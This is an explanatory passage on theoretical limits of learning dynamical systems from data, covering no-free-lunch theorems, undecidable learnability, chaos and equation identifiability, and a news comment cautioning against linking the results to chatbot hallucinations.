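Mathematicians had proved limits on learning long before 2026. The best known are the no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s, by David Wolpert and, for optimisation, by Wolpert and William Macready. In the version for learning, the learner sees the right labels for some inputs and has to predict the rest. Suppose there are eight inputs, each labelled yes or no, and the learner knows five of the labels. There are eight possible combinations for the other three, and all of them fit the data. Averaged over these combinations, every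 prediction method gets half of the three labels right. The data do not determine the answer, so the learner has to assume that some combinations are more likely than others. In the Cambridge result, all the readings together do determine the answer, and the failure concerns the worst case, not an average over all cases.

In *Learnability Can Be Undecidable* (2019), Shai Ben-David and colleagues found a stranger limit, a learning problem that the standard axioms of mathematics can prove neither solvable nor unsolvable. The learner receives random samples from an unknown distribution over finitely many numbers between 0 and 1, and must name a finite set of numbers that contains nearly as much of the probability as possible. Whether any learner can do this for all such distributions depends on how many real numbers there are, in the sense of set theory. The axioms don't settle this, because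 they can neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, which says that no size of infinity lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers.

If the continuum hypothesis is true, the numbers between 0 and 1 have an order in which only countably many come before any given number, so one can label each number's predecessors 1, 2, 3 and so on. One can then compress three sample points to two by keeping the last in this order, z, and whichever of the others has the higher label among z's predecessors. From these two points, one can construct a finite set that contains the discarded point, consisting of z and all its predecessors up to that label. This compression makes learning possible. If the infinity of real numbers is sufficiently large, no such scheme exists and learning fails. The learner here can be any mathematical function, and no computer could carry out the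 construction. Colbrook and colleagues' theorems don't depend on such an undecidable assumption.

The work most closely related to the 2026 paper is *The Difficulty of Computing Stable and Accurate Neural Networks* (2022), by Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen. It studies networks that reconstruct an image from incomplete measurements, as in medical scanning. For certain families of such problems, a stable and accurate network provably exists, but no training algorithm can compute it to a given number of digits, say ten. Randomised algorithms cannot do so with a probability above one half. In the same families, an algorithm can reach nine digits but may need an arbitrarily large amount of training data, while it can reach eight with a limited amount. An algorithm can obtain the training data to any precision, but it cannot tell when it has enough, because tiny changes to the data can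 abruptly change the right network. This is the same kind of obstacle as a twist too small to have shown up in the readings. However, the 2022 paper limits the accuracy of an answer that must come after a finite time, whereas a procedure in the Koopman theorem may go on revising its output forever.

A more common limit arises when some behaviour never appears in the data. The damped Duffing oscillator, for example, settles into one of two valleys. Someone who has recordings only from the right-hand valley can learn the motion there very accurately and still know nothing about the left-hand one, because countless rules agree on the right and differ on the left. More recordings from the right do not help. Extra knowledge can again make up for the missing data. If the equations are known to be low-degree polynomials, a good fit in one valley also determines the motion in the other. This problem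 does not arise in the Cambridge theorem, where the procedure may measure anywhere.

### When chaos helps

*When is a System Discoverable from Data?*, published in November 2025 by Zakhar Shumaylov, Peter Zaika and colleagues, shows that chaos can make a system's equations uniquely identifiable from a single recording, meaning that only one rule F fits it. This seems to contradict the idea that chaos makes learning hard, but the result assumes that the recording is endless and exact.

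If the system is chaotic everywhere, some path comes arbitrarily close to every state. Two continuous rules that agree along this path must then agree everywhere. Many chaotic systems, however, settle on an attractor that fills only part of the space. For these, the theorem requires F to be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. The difference between two analytic rules is also analytic. In a space of d dimensions, an analytic function that is not zero everywhere can be zero only on a set of dimension at most d − 1. The attractor of the Lorenz system, in three dimensions, has a dimension of about 2.06, so two analytic rules that agree on it are the same rule.

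A pendulum-like oscillator shows what goes wrong in regular motion. The equations

dx/dt = y, dy/dt = −x

carry a state that starts at (1, 0) around the circle of radius 1. If we multiply both right-hand sides by x² + y², the motion on this circle stays the same, because x² + y² is 1 there. On the circle of radius 2, however, the new system moves four times as fast. A recording from the first circle cannot distinguish the two. More generally, any analytic system with an analytic conserved quantity, such as energy, has this problem, since each path stays on a surface where that quantity is constant. Adding a law that fixes both the speed and the direction relative to the centre makes the oscillator's equations unique again.

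The paper's subtitle, "Discovery Requires Chaos", is somewhat too strong. For continuous rules, the proof requires a path that comes close to every state, but regular motion can also have such a path, such as turning a circle repeatedly by an irrational fraction of a full turn.

Identifying a rule, forecasting a path and finding a spectrum are different tasks, so there is no real conflict with the Cambridge theorem. The doubling map of the circle, for example, is chaotic. An endless exact recording of almost any path identifies the rule, because the path comes close to every state. Forecasting is hard, since an error of a millionth of a radian grows to about one radian in 20 steps. But someone who knows that the map preserves measure and is not invertible needs no data to find its approximate point spectrum, which Colbrook and colleagues point out is the whole unit circle for all such maps.

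By contrast, forecasting the disguised half turn of the disc is easy, but a single recording visits at most two states, so it reveals almost nothing about the rule elsewhere. The procedure fails to find the spectrum, even though the spectrum has only two points.

Another task is to learn a system's long-run statistics. In *Generative Adversarial Learning from Deterministic Processes*, Kühl and Gottschalk (2026) study generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial data and another tries to distinguish it from real data. They prove that an idealised version of this method can recover the invariant distribution of certain chaotic systems, which describes how much time the system spends in each region. A model can learn this distribution correctly and still be unable to forecast a single path for long.

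Real data may also be too imprecise for a researcher to identify the right equations, even when only one set fits perfect data. *When is a System Discoverable from Data?* leaves open whether small errors in a recording lead to only small errors in the equations. *Deficiency of equation-finding approach to data-driven modeling of dynamical systems* (2025) gives reason to doubt that they do, because equations with quite different structures produced chaotic attractors that were almost impossible to tell apart.

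### Independent comment

Independent comment on the Cambridge paper is hard to find, but the Russian site SecurityLab published a news article about it the day after the University's announcement. In *У ИИ действительно нет пределов?* ("Does AI really have no limits?"), Antipov (2026) writes that the work does not prove that chatbot hallucinations arise from this mechanism, and calls the connection a mathematical analogy. Antipov adds that language models have a different structure, and that their errors also depend on their training, their data and the way they generate text.

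This is a journalist's assessment, not a specialist's review of the proofs. The 50 per cent bound concerns guarantees for a whole class of systems, but the article shows how easily readers can misunderstand it. According to Antipov, an algorithm may in extreme cases guess right about half the time, and no amount of data can raise that figure.
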